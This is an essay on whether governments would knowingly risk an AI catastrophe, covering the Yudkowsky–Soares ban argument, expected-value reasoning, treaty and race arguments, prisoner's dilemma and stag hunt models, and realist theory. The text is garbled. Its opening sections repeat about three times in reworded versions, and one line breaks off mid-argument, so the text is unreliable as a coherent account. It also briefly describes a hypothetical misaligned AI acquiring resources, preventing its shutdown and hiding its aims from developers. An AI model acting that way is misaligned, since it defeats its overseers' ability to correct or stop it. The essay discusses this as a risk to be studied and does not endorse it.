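# Would a government knowingly cause a catastrophe? State rationality in arguments about AI risk

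## What would it mean for a government to choose a catastrophe?

State rationality is the assumption that a government acts on its beliefs to pursue consistent goals, the first of which is survival. It matters in debates about artificial intelligence because some researchers think future AI systems could destroy nations or the human species, and people on both sides of that question base arguments on what governments would do about such a danger. Some expect governments to halt the technology before it becomes deadly. Others think rival powers could agree on a ban, or that stopping would be too risky for any great power.

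Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state the assumption most plainly in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain, would kill everyone on Earth if anybody built it with methods like today's. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page of the supplement, answers that no country would refuse a ban on building superintelligence if it understood the threat. Nations sometimes go to war or practise brinkmanship, deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster so that the opponent gives way first, but "they don't actively pursue their own destruction". The page's example is North Korea, which broke international law to build nuclear weapons but has never fired them at its enemies, because (on this account) its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war.

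The feared mechanism is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why this could happen without malice. Developers train a system by rewarding what it does, but they mostly cannot see why it does it. Many goals would produce the same rewarded behaviour in training but different behaviour once the system is deployed. Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a very capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to take resources and prevent people from switching it off. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared humanity's position to that of ants whose hill lies in a valley that engineers want to flood for a hydroelectric scheme.

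Yudkowsky and Soares regard this outcome as practically certain on the present path. Other specialists do not, and Kraus (2025) reviewed their book under the headline *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The disagreement matters a good deal here because the claim about governments comes with a concession about odds. The If Anyone Builds It page grants that some state might be reckless enough to try if AI had a 95 percent chance of giving its creator great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, but says the real odds are nothing like that.

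But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that median expert forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 percent, with higher figures for catastrophes short of extinction. A government that accepted the median forecast for extinction would therefore be close to the case that Yudkowsky and Soares concede. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises the same difficulty when it asks how governments should respond if the chance of extinction were "only" 10 percent.

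Expected value is the standard way to compare gambles of this kind. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose that a leader gives a safe victory the value 1, the present state of affairs 0, and extinction some negative value −*D*. At the conceded odds, building the system is worth

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × *D*,

which is above zero as long as *D* is less than 19. A leader who thinks extinction ten times as bad as victory is good gets 0.45 and goes ahead. One who thinks it a hundred times as bad gets −4.05 and holds back. Both want to live, and they agree on every fact about the machine. The calculation also flatters restraint by valuing it at zero, since a rival might build the system anyway and leave the abstaining state worse off than it is now. So a dislike of one's own destruction, however sincere, does not settle whether one will run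 a 5 percent risk of it.

### Four things the word "choose" can mean

A government might choose a catastrophe in the sense of wanting it, with national destruction as the purpose of its policy. In this sense, the claim that states do not pursue their own destruction is very hard to fault. People can worry about AI without imagining such a government.

A government might also pursue some other aim by doing something it believes is certain to cause the catastrophe. If North Korea launched a nuclear attack on the United States, for example, its aim might be victory or revenge, but its leadership would expect to be annihilated in return. The claim that a government would not knowingly cause a catastrophe is strong here too. The restraint of nuclear states over eight decades fits it, but the example may apply less well to AI. Everybody understands what a nuclear bomb does, and an enemy that had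 been attacked would have every reason to retaliate, whereas the destruction that might follow from an AI project is a forecast on which experts disagree.

Accepting a known probability of catastrophe is different, and states have done it. On Rendall and colleagues' reading of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. They quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who see a parallel in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials who found it unacceptable to fall behind a rival might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI. The claim that a government would not knowingly cause a catastrophe is compatible with such conduct, since brinkmanship means deliberately risking destruction.

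A government can also fail to prevent a catastrophe. Climate change is a familiar example, since no government decided to heat the planet. *People will try to make ASI*, an online dialogue about artificial superintelligence (ASI) between a worried Alice and a more confident Bob, uses the weak response to this well-established danger as a guide to how humanity might treat AI. Rendall and colleagues make a similar argument about nuclear war. They argue that states behave as if deterrence will work forever because nuclear war has not happened so far, although they consider its failure in the long run a statistical near-certainty. A wish to survive does not help much in such cases, because no single decision seems fatal.

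Scholars disagree about what this kind of neglect proves. The political scientist Nathan Sears took states' failure to remove threats to all humanity as evidence against realism, the school of international relations that treats survival as a state's first concern. He reasoned that if humanity dies, so does every nation, so a state that wants to survive should try to remove such threats. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree that states have failed to do this but reject Sears's conclusion. They argue that a state may leave a threat to humanity in place because removing it would expose the state to a likelier threat to itself. Their reply preserves the assumption that states are rational but removes most of the reassurance people take from it, since a rational state could see a danger to everyone, weigh it, and choose not to remove it.

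### Reassurance, treaty and race

Three arguments about AI use the assumption, and they need different things from it. The most hopeful is the one that Bob defends in the dialogue. Set out in steps, with the premise about leaders made explicit, it runs:

1. If AI is going to threaten a nation's survival, the danger will become obvious and widely accepted years beforehand.
2. Leaders do not knowingly bring about the destruction of their own people.
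3. Leaders who see the danger are able to stop the work that causes it.
4. Therefore governments will stop dangerous AI in time.

Alice barely challenges the second premise. She attacks the first by pointing out that AI companies have commercial reasons to believe their products are safe, that people quickly get used to each new capability, and that a clever enough system might hide its aims while its developers could still punish it. Her objection to the third premise seems to me more damaging.

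## What would it mean for a government to choose a catastrophe?

State rationality is the assumption that a government makes decisions based on its beliefs to serve consistent goals, above all survival. It matters in debates about artificial intelligence because some researchers think future AI systems could destroy whole nations or the human species, and much would depend on how governments respond to that danger. Some people expect governments to halt the technology before it becomes deadly. Others think rival powers could agree on a ban, and still others think stopping would be too dangerous for any great power.

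Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state the assumption plainly in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain, would kill everyone on Earth if anybody built it with methods like today's. One objection to a ban on building it is that some country would refuse to join. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page of the supplement, answers that no country would refuse if it understood the threat. Nations sometimes go to war or practise brinkmanship, deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster so that the opponent gives way first, but "they don't actively pursue their own destruction". The page's example is North Korea, which broke international law to build nuclear weapons but has never fired them at its enemies, because (on this account) its leaders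 know that nobody wins a nuclear war.

The feared mechanism is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why this could happen without malice on the system's part. Developers train a system by rewarding what it does, and they mostly cannot see why it does it. Many different goals would produce the same rewarded behaviour in training but different behaviour after deployment. A very capable system with the wrong goal would also have reason to acquire resources and prevent people from shutting it down, because both make almost any goal easier to reach. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared humanity to ants whose anthill is on land that engineers want to flood for a hydroelectric scheme.

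Yudkowsky and Soares regard this outcome as practically certain on the present path. Other specialists do not, and Kraus (2025) titled a review of their book *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The disagreement matters here because the claim about governments depends on the odds. The If Anyone Builds It page grants that some state might be reckless enough to try building AI if it had a 95 percent chance of giving its creator great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, but it says the real odds are nothing like that.

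But Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 percent, with higher figures for catastrophes short of extinction. A government that accepted the median expert forecast of extinction would therefore be close to the case that Yudkowsky and Soares concede. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises the same difficulty when it asks how governments should respond if the chance of extinction were "only" 10 percent.

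Expected value is the standard way to compare gambles of this kind. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose that a leader gives a safe victory the value 1, the present state of affairs 0, and extinction some negative value −*D*. At the conceded odds, building the system is worth

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × *D*,

which is above zero as long as *D* is less than 19. A leader who thinks extinction ten times as bad as victory is good gets 0.45 and goes ahead. One who thinks it a hundred times as bad gets −4.05 and holds back. Both want to live, and they agree on every fact about the machine. The calculation also flatters restraint by valuing it at zero, since a rival might build the system anyway and leave the abstaining state worse off than it is now. So a dislike of one's own destruction, however sincere, does not settle whether one will run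 a 5 percent risk of it.

### Four things the word "choose" can mean

A government might choose a catastrophe in the sense of wanting it, with national destruction as the purpose of its policy. In this sense, the claim that states do not pursue their own destruction is very hard to dispute, but people can worry about AI without imagining such a government.

A government might also do something it believes is certain to cause the catastrophe, for the sake of some other aim. North Korea's leadership, for example, might launch a nuclear attack on the United States for victory or revenge, expecting its own annihilation to follow. The claim that governments don't make such choices is strong here too, and North Korea's restraint fits it. But the example is only a limited guide to AI, because experts disagree about whether an AI project would lead to destruction. Everybody understands what a nuclear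 bomb does, and the United States would have strong motives to retaliate.

Accepting a known probability of catastrophe is different, and states have done it. Rendall and colleagues interpret the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a case in which the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. They quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who suggest that officials who found it unacceptable to fall behind a rival might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI, and who see a parallel in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The claim does little to rule out such conduct and even allows for it, since brinkmanship means deliberately running a risk of destruction.

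A government can also simply fail to prevent a catastrophe. No government set out to cause climate change, yet the response has been weak even though the danger is well established. *People will try to make ASI* (artificial superintelligence), an online dialogue between a worried Alice and a more confident Bob, treats that response as a guide to how humanity might handle AI. Rendall and colleagues give nuclear deterrence as another example. They argue that it is statistically almost certain to fail in the long run, but states behave as if it will work forever because nuclear war has not happened so far. Wanting to survive does not help much in such cases, because no single decision seems fatal.

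Scholars dispute what this kind of neglect proves. Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, took states' failure to remove threats to all humanity as a challenge to realism, the school of thought that treats survival as a state's first concern. He reasoned that if humanity dies, so does every nation, so a state that seeks survival ought to remove such threats. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) agree that states have failed to do this but disagree that it counts against realism. A state may leave a threat to humanity in place because removing it would expose the state to a likelier threat to itself. Their reply preserves the assumption that states are rational but removes most of the reassurance people draw from it, because a rational state could recognize a danger to everyone, weigh it, and still leave it in place.

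### Reassurance, treaty and race

Three arguments about AI use the assumption, and they need different things from it. The most hopeful is the one that Bob defends in the dialogue. Set out in steps, with the premise about leaders made explicit, it runs:

1. If AI is going to threaten a nation's survival, the danger will become obvious and widely accepted years beforehand.
2. Leaders do not knowingly bring about the destruction of their own people.
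3. Leaders who see the danger are able to stop the work that causes it.
4. Therefore governments will stop dangerous AI in time.

Alice mostly accepts that people do not want to die, but she doubts that the danger will become obvious. AI companies have commercial reasons to believe their products are safe, people quickly get used to each new capability, and a clever enough system might hide its aims while its developers could still punish it. She also doubts that alarm would stop the work. People can treat a frightening result as proof that "we" must get powerful AI before some worse company or nation does. A developer that has invested a lot of money may respond to a warning sign by training the system further until the sign disappears, which might only teach the system to conceal the problem.

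These are conjectures about human behaviour, and the dialogue supports them with examples rather than measurements. But Bob's expectation of early consensus has no better support, and the reassurance argument depends on it. The argument requires recognition, meaning that decision-makers believe the danger is real and have a rough idea of its probability, not just that they have received a warning.

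Yudkowsky and Soares do not count on recognition arriving by itself. Their argument for a treaty makes everything conditional on it:

1. Anyone who built superintelligence with foreseeable methods would kill everyone, themselves included.
2. Leaders can come to believe this.
3. Leaders who believe it, and who want to live, prefer that nobody build the system, their own country included.
4. Governments can detect an attempt to build it, and can deter a leader who still does not believe.
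5. Therefore governments that understand the danger will sign a ban and help to enforce it.

*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti 2026) makes the same argument, that no country has an interest in any actor, itself included, building superintelligence. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, gives the most concrete case for detection. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed to make them. The data centres draw as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images. He also expects this opportunity for detection to close within years, as better algorithms and smaller chips reduce what a builder needs.

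The If Anyone Builds It page relies on other states to deter a leader who remains unconvinced. If the leaders of the United States, China, Russia and several other powers believed that their lives depended on nobody building superintelligence, and announced that they would act in self-defence, a sceptical government would probably not test them. Force is the last resort, and the page cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. This makes the treaty argument stronger, because it does not require every government to be well informed or even sane. The precedent is weaker when the holdout has nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless, which is how AI research looks to a government that is not yet afraid of it.

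Supporters of a ban know that the hard part is getting governments to recognize the danger. The book's website has *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, meant for major governments "if they recognized the dangers". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that the political will does not yet exist, and Miotti writes that most policymakers still do not take the danger seriously.

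The race argument looks at the same survival-seeking governments and draws the opposite lesson:

1. The first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage over all others.
2. A state that puts its survival first cannot accept a rival with such an advantage.
3. The rival knows this too, and will build the system if it can.
4. Therefore the state must get there first.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case for the United States in a widely read 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*. The same year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human cognitive work. Rendall and colleagues doubt the premise that China is racing towards superintelligence, and trace much of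 that story to American companies with an interest in telling it. Roussel and colleagues, however, report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to a roadmap towards superintelligence announced by the head of the Chinese company Alibaba and backed by more than 53 billion dollars of investment.

If the rival is racing, though, the treaty argument and the race argument both assume that states understand what superintelligence is and want above all to survive. They differ on whether the greater threat to survival is the machine or the rival who owns it. Katzke and Futerman start from these shared assumptions, grant the race argument its premises, and ask what else follows. A system able to overwhelm any military would, once out of control, be as deadly to its builder as a victorious enemy. An advantage that large would require AI capabilities to advance very fast, which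 would leave the least time for methods of control to catch up. And a rival that understood all this and cared about its survival would have reason to attack the project before it was completed.

I would be too quick to conclude that racing is irrational.

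## What would it mean for a government to choose a catastrophe?

State rationality is the assumption that a government makes decisions based on its beliefs to serve consistent goals, with survival first. It matters in debates about artificial intelligence because some researchers think future AI systems could destroy whole nations or the human species, and the outcome would depend largely on how governments responded to that danger. Some people expect governments to halt the technology before it becomes deadly. Others think rival powers could agree on a ban, and still others think no great power can safely stop.

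Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state the assumption in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain, would kill everyone on Earth if anybody built it with methods like today's. An obvious objection to a ban on building it is that some country would refuse to join. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page of the supplement, answers that no country would refuse if it understood the threat. It grants that nations sometimes go to war or practise brinkmanship, deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster so that the opponent gives way first, but says "they don't actively pursue their own destruction". It gives the example of North Korea, which broke international law to build nuclear weapons but has never fired them at its enemies because, on this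 account, its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war.

The feared mechanism is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain why this could happen even if the system has no malice. Developers train a system by rewarding what it does, and they mostly cannot see why it does it. Many different goals would produce the same rewarded behaviour in training but different behaviour once the system is in use. Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to shut the system down, so a very capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to secure both. Stephen Hawking compared humanity to ants whose hill is on land that engineers want to flood for a hydroelectric scheme.

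Yudkowsky and Soares regard this outcome as practically certain on the present path. Other specialists do not, and Kraus (2025) titled a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The disagreement matters here because the claim about governments depends on the odds. The If Anyone Builds It page grants that some state might be reckless enough to try if AI had a 95 percent chance of giving its creator great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, but it argues that the real odds look nothing like that.

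But Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that median forecasts of the chance of human extinction from AI are often around 5 percent, with higher figures for catastrophes short of extinction. A government that accepted the median expert forecast of extinction would therefore be close to the case that Yudkowsky and Soares concede. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also asks how governments should respond if the chance of extinction were "only" 10 percent.

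Expected value is the standard way to compare gambles of this kind. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose that a leader gives a safe victory the value 1, the present state of affairs 0, and extinction some negative value −*D*. At the conceded odds, building the system is worth

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × *D*,

which is above zero as long as *D* is less than 19. A leader who thinks extinction ten times as bad as victory is good gets 0.45 and goes ahead. One who thinks it a hundred times as bad gets −4.05 and holds back. Both want to live, and they agree on every fact about the machine. The calculation also flatters restraint by valuing it at zero, since a rival might build the system anyway and leave the abstaining state worse off than it is now. So a dislike of one's own destruction, however sincere, does not settle whether one will run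 a 5 percent risk of it.

### Four things the word "choose" can mean

A government might choose a catastrophe in the sense of wanting it, with national destruction as the purpose of its policy. In this sense, the claim that states do not pursue their own destruction is very hard to dispute, but people can worry about AI without imagining such a government.

A government might also do something it is certain will cause the catastrophe, for the sake of another aim. A North Korean nuclear attack on the United States would be an example. The leadership might seek victory or revenge, but it would expect its own annihilation to follow. The claim that a government would not do this is strong here too, and North Korea's restraint fits it. But the example may apply only partly to AI. Everybody understands what a nuclear bomb does, and the United States would have every motive to retaliate, whereas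 the destruction that might follow from an AI project is a forecast on which experts differ.

States have, however, accepted a known probability of catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues interpret the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a case in which the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. They quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who suggest that officials who found it unacceptable to fall behind a rival might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI, and who see a parallel in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The claim that no government would knowingly choose a catastrophe does not rule out such conduct, because brinkmanship means deliberately risking destruction, not choosing it.

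A government can also fail to prevent a catastrophe it never chose. No government decided to warm the planet, for example, but the response to climate change has been weak even though the danger is well established. *People will try to make ASI* (artificial superintelligence), an online dialogue between a worried Alice and a more confident Bob, treats that response as a guide to how humanity might handle AI. Rendall and colleagues give the example of nuclear war. States behave as if deterrence will work forever because nuclear war has not happened so far, but Rendall and colleagues think deterrence is statistically almost certain to fail in the long run. Wanting to survive does not help much in such cases, because no single decision looks fatal.

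Scholars disagree about what such neglect proves. Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, took the failure of states to remove threats to all humanity as a challenge to realism, the school of thought that treats survival as a state's first concern. He reasoned that a state seeking to survive should act to remove these threats, since no nation would outlive humanity. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts that states have failed to do this but denies that the failure counts against realism. A state may leave a threat to humanity in place because removing it would expose the state to a likelier threat to itself. This reply preserves the assumption that states are rational but removes most of the comfort people draw from it, because a rational state could weigh the danger to everyone and still choose to leave it in place.

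### Reassurance, treaty and race

Three arguments about AI use the assumption, and they need different things from it. The most hopeful is the one that Bob defends in the dialogue. Set out in steps, with its premise about leaders made explicit, it runs:

1. If AI is going to threaten a nation's survival, the danger will become obvious and widely accepted years beforehand.
2. Leaders do not knowingly bring about the destruction of their own people.
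3. Leaders who see the danger are able to stop the work that causes it.
4. Therefore governments will stop dangerous AI in time.

Alice mainly disputes the steps about recognition and control. She doubts that the danger will become obvious, because AI companies have commercial reasons to believe their products are safe, people quickly get used to each new capability, and a clever enough system might hide its aims while its developers could still punish it. She also doubts that alarm would stop the work. People can take a frightening result as proof that "we" must get powerful AI before some worse company or nation does. A developer that has invested a lot of money may respond to a warning sign by training the system further until the sign disappears, which might only teach the system to hide the problem.

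These are conjectures about human behaviour, and the dialogue supports them with examples rather than measurements. But Bob's expectation of early consensus is no better supported, and the reassurance argument depends on it. The argument requires recognition, meaning that decision-makers who receive a warning also believe the danger is real and have a rough idea of its probability.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not count on recognition arriving by itself. Their argument for a treaty makes everything conditional on it:

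1. Anyone who built superintelligence with foreseeable methods would kill everyone, themselves included.
2. Leaders can come to believe this.
3. Leaders who believe it, and who want to live, prefer that nobody build the system, their own country included.
4. Governments can detect an attempt to build it, and can deter a leader who still does not believe.
5. Therefore governments that understand the danger will sign a ban and help to enforce it.

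Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, makes the same argument, that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building superintelligence. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, thinks detection is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed to make them. The data centres also draw as much power as small cities and show up on satellite images. He expects the opportunity to close, perhaps within a few years, as better algorithms and more efficient chips reduce what a builder needs.

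The If Anyone Builds It page relies on other states to deter a leader who remains unconvinced. If the leaders of the United States, China, Russia and several other powers believed that their lives depended on nobody building superintelligence, and announced that they would act in self-defence, a sceptical government would probably not test them. Force is the last resort, and the page cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. The treaty argument is therefore stronger than it first looks, because it does not require every government to be well informed. The precedent is weaker when the holdout has nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless, and AI research looks harmless to a government that is not yet alarmed by it.

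Supporters of a ban know that the hard part is getting governments to recognize the danger. The book's website has *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, meant for major governments "if they recognized the dangers". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that the political will does not yet exist, and Miotti writes that most policymakers still do not take the danger seriously.

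The race argument starts from the same survival-seeking governments and reaches the opposite conclusion:

1. The first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage over all others.
2. A state that puts its survival first cannot accept a rival with such an advantage.
3. The rival knows this too, and will build the system if it can.
4. Therefore the state must get there first.

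Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case for the United States in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. That year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human cognitive work. Rendall and colleagues question the premise about the rival, doubting that China is racing towards superintelligence at all. They note that much of the lobbying behind the race story comes from the technology industry. In support of the premise, Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited an announcement by the head of the Chinese company Alibaba of a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

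Even if the rival is racing, the treaty argument and the race argument share the premise that informed states want above all to survive. They differ on whether the greater threat to survival is the AI system or the rival that owns it. Katzke and Futerman build on the shared premise by granting the race argument's premises and asking what else follows. A system able to overwhelm any military would, if it escaped control, be as deadly to its builder as a victorious enemy. An advantage that large would require AI capabilities to advance very fast, which would leave the least time to develop methods of control. A rival that understood all this and cared about its survival would have reason to attack the project before it was completed.

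This is an effective reply to the view that putting survival first requires a government to race, but it does not show that survival requires a treaty. A government can accept every step of the critique and still race if it considers loss of control unlikely and victory by a hostile state likely.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt

What one government should do also depends on what it expects the other to do, so researchers use game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because a friend who switched shops would end up alone. The theory identifies which outcomes are stable but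 does not predict which of them the friends will reach.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses nuclear weapons to explain two games that recur in the AI debate. Suppose that building a nuclear arsenal costs a state 1, and that if only one state builds, it can take 2 from its rival. If both build, each pays the cost and takes nothing. The first number in each cell is State A's payoff and the second is State B's.

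| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| A builds | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

A does better by building whether B refrains (1 against 0) or builds (−1 against −2). The same holds for B, so both build and end at −1, although each would prefer the 0 they would get if both refrained. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual building is its only Nash equilibrium.

Now suppose both states have their weapons and must decide whether to fire them. Each can retaliate after an attack, but a state that strikes also weakens any attack the enemy can make.

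| | B refrains | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| A strikes | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

If B refrains, A should refrain too (0 rather than −2). If B strikes, A loses slightly less by striking (−4 rather than −5). The game has two equilibria, one peaceful and one ruinous, and both states prefer the peaceful one. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each will wait for the stag if he trusts the other to wait.

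In an AI race, pausing corresponds to refraining, and racing to building or striking. What a treaty has to do depends on which game the race is. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a state gains by racing even when it is sure its rival will pause, so a ban needs penalties heavy enough to change the payoffs. In a stag hunt, a state that is sure its rival will pause has no reason to race, so the treaty's main task is to provide that assurance. Abraham, Kavner and Moon use the pessimistic label in the title of their report for the research organisation RAND, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In the model in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma while the chance of catastrophe is low and becomes a stag hunt once that chance is high enough.

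Disaster is possible even in the stag hunt. Two governments that both want to survive and would prefer a joint pause may still race because each fears that the other will. Each would have made its best reply to what it expected, though neither wanted the result. The tables also treat each country as one player with one set of preferences, a simplification that Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. They note that a governing party in the United States is also trying to keep power within a four-year presidential cycle, and that the short-term choices that serve this end may conflict with the nation's long-term interest.

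## What does it mean for a state to be rational?

People who call a state rational are treating it as one player. They may also mean that its goals are consistent and it chooses means to suit them, that its beliefs fit the evidence, or that it ranks survival above everything else. A state can be rational in one of these senses and fail badly in another.

In *Rationality*, the philosopher Jon Elster (2016) calls the view that rationality is only consistency the "thin theory". On this view, a rational person can believe or want anything, as long as their beliefs don't contradict each other, their desires don't contradict each other, and their actions suit both. Elster's broader theory also requires that the beliefs rest on the available evidence and that the desires are in some sense the person's own.

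Neither theory implies that a state wants to survive. Scholars of international relations add that as a separate assumption about preferences. Kahler (1998), in *Rationality in International Relations*, calls accounts that make such assumptions "thick", using a term from the political scientist John Ferejohn.

A state can be rational in the thin sense and still bring about its own destruction, as Melos did. In 416 BC Athens demanded that this small island city submit and pay tribute. The Melians refused, and Athens besieged them. When they surrendered, the Athenians killed the men and sold the women and children into slavery. According to the historian Thucydides, the Melian leaders said they hoped for help from Sparta, which never came. If they really expected a Spartan fleet, refusing was a sensible way to try to keep both their lives and their independence, though they were wrong about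 Sparta. If they instead expected no help and preferred death to subjection after seven centuries of freedom, their beliefs were accurate and their choice was just as consistent with their beliefs and goals.

### Waltz and the survival assumption

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the standard realist source for the idea that survival comes first. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, reduces Waltz's theory to two assumptions: states live under anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above them, and their primary motive is to survive. Since a state can't rely on anyone to rescue it, each must watch its power relative to its rivals. Waltz concluded that a prudent state tries above all to stop others from gaining at its expense, and that it does not try to dominate the system, because the other great powers would unite against it.

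By a state's survival, Waltz means keeping its sovereignty, which is different from keeping its people alive. The two usually go together, but at Melos the people could have saved their lives by giving up their independence to Athens. A government that accepted some chance of everyone's death to escape foreign domination could still be putting survival first in Waltz's sense.

Waltz also did not claim that states pursue survival well. When the political scientist Robert Keohane described him as assuming that states are rational, as people often do, Waltz answered that political leaders cannot make the "nicely calculated decisions" that the word "rational" suggests. He relied instead on selection, in which states that follow successful practices tend to rise and those that don't "fall by the wayside". He saw plenty of the second kind in history, since Napoleonic France, imperial Germany, imperial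 Japan and Nazi Germany all made bids for regional dominance that were foolish according to his theory.

This kind of selection requires many trials and survivors who can learn from the losers. It might explain why long-lived states are usually careful about invading their neighbours. But states could not learn in this way to be careful with a technology whose first serious failure killed everybody, so Waltz's theory supports optimism about AI much less than its emphasis on survival suggests.

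Mearsheimer, also a realist, thinks Waltz should have assumed that states are rational. He argues that if great powers are often reckless, a theory that cannot predict their behaviour will not reliably predict the results of that behaviour either. By rational, he means that states are aware of their surroundings and think intelligently about how to survive, weighing each strategy's likely success, benefits and drawbacks over both the short and long term. He still expects rational states to make miscalculations that can seriously harm them, because rivals have reasons to bluff about their strength and hide their aims, and nobody knows beforehand how an army will perform.

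Barry Posen, another realist whom Mearsheimer discusses, takes a position between the two. He argues that states follow strategic logic when others seriously threaten them, but that in calmer times the bad habits of their military organisations take over. If he is right, how a government handles AI would depend heavily on whether it already saw a threat, and on whether it thought the threat came from the technology or from a foreign rival.

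### Credible theories and deliberation

In their 2023 book *How States Think*, Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato tried to show that states normally act rationally. They assess goals and strategy separately. *What Makes a State Rational?* (Gluck, 2023) explains that they call a state "goal rational" if its primary aim is its own survival, and that they think almost all states pass this test. Strategic rationality has two conditions. Policymakers must reason from a credible theory, which needs realistic assumptions, a consistent account of cause and effect, and good evidence. The state must then combine their views through "robust and uninhibited" debate, after which somebody with final authority decides. The process doesn't qualify if participants lie, coerce others or withhold information. Mearsheimer and Rosato judge rationality by how leaders decide, so a rational decision can still turn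 out badly.

Mearsheimer and Rosato deliberately depart from the expected-value calculation that economists favour. They think leaders know too little about international politics to put probabilities on outcomes, and must therefore reason from theories about how the world works. Gluck replies that the world is uncertain but not random. An American government sensibly spends more on preventing terrorist attacks than on preparing for a British landing in Massachusetts, and it can justify that only by judging a terrorist attack more likely.

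To test their claim, Mearsheimer and Rosato examined five decisions about grand strategy and five made in crises, including Germany's decision for war in 1914, its invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor and the expansion of NATO in the 1990s. Doğan (2024), reviewing the book in *Insight Turkey*, notes that they chose these cases because other scholars commonly call them nonrational. If even these decisions were rational, less notorious ones presumably were too. Critics had called NATO expansion pointless and extremely dangerous, for example. Mearsheimer and Rosato found that American officials were split between credible liberal and realist theories and debated freely before President Clinton chose to expand.

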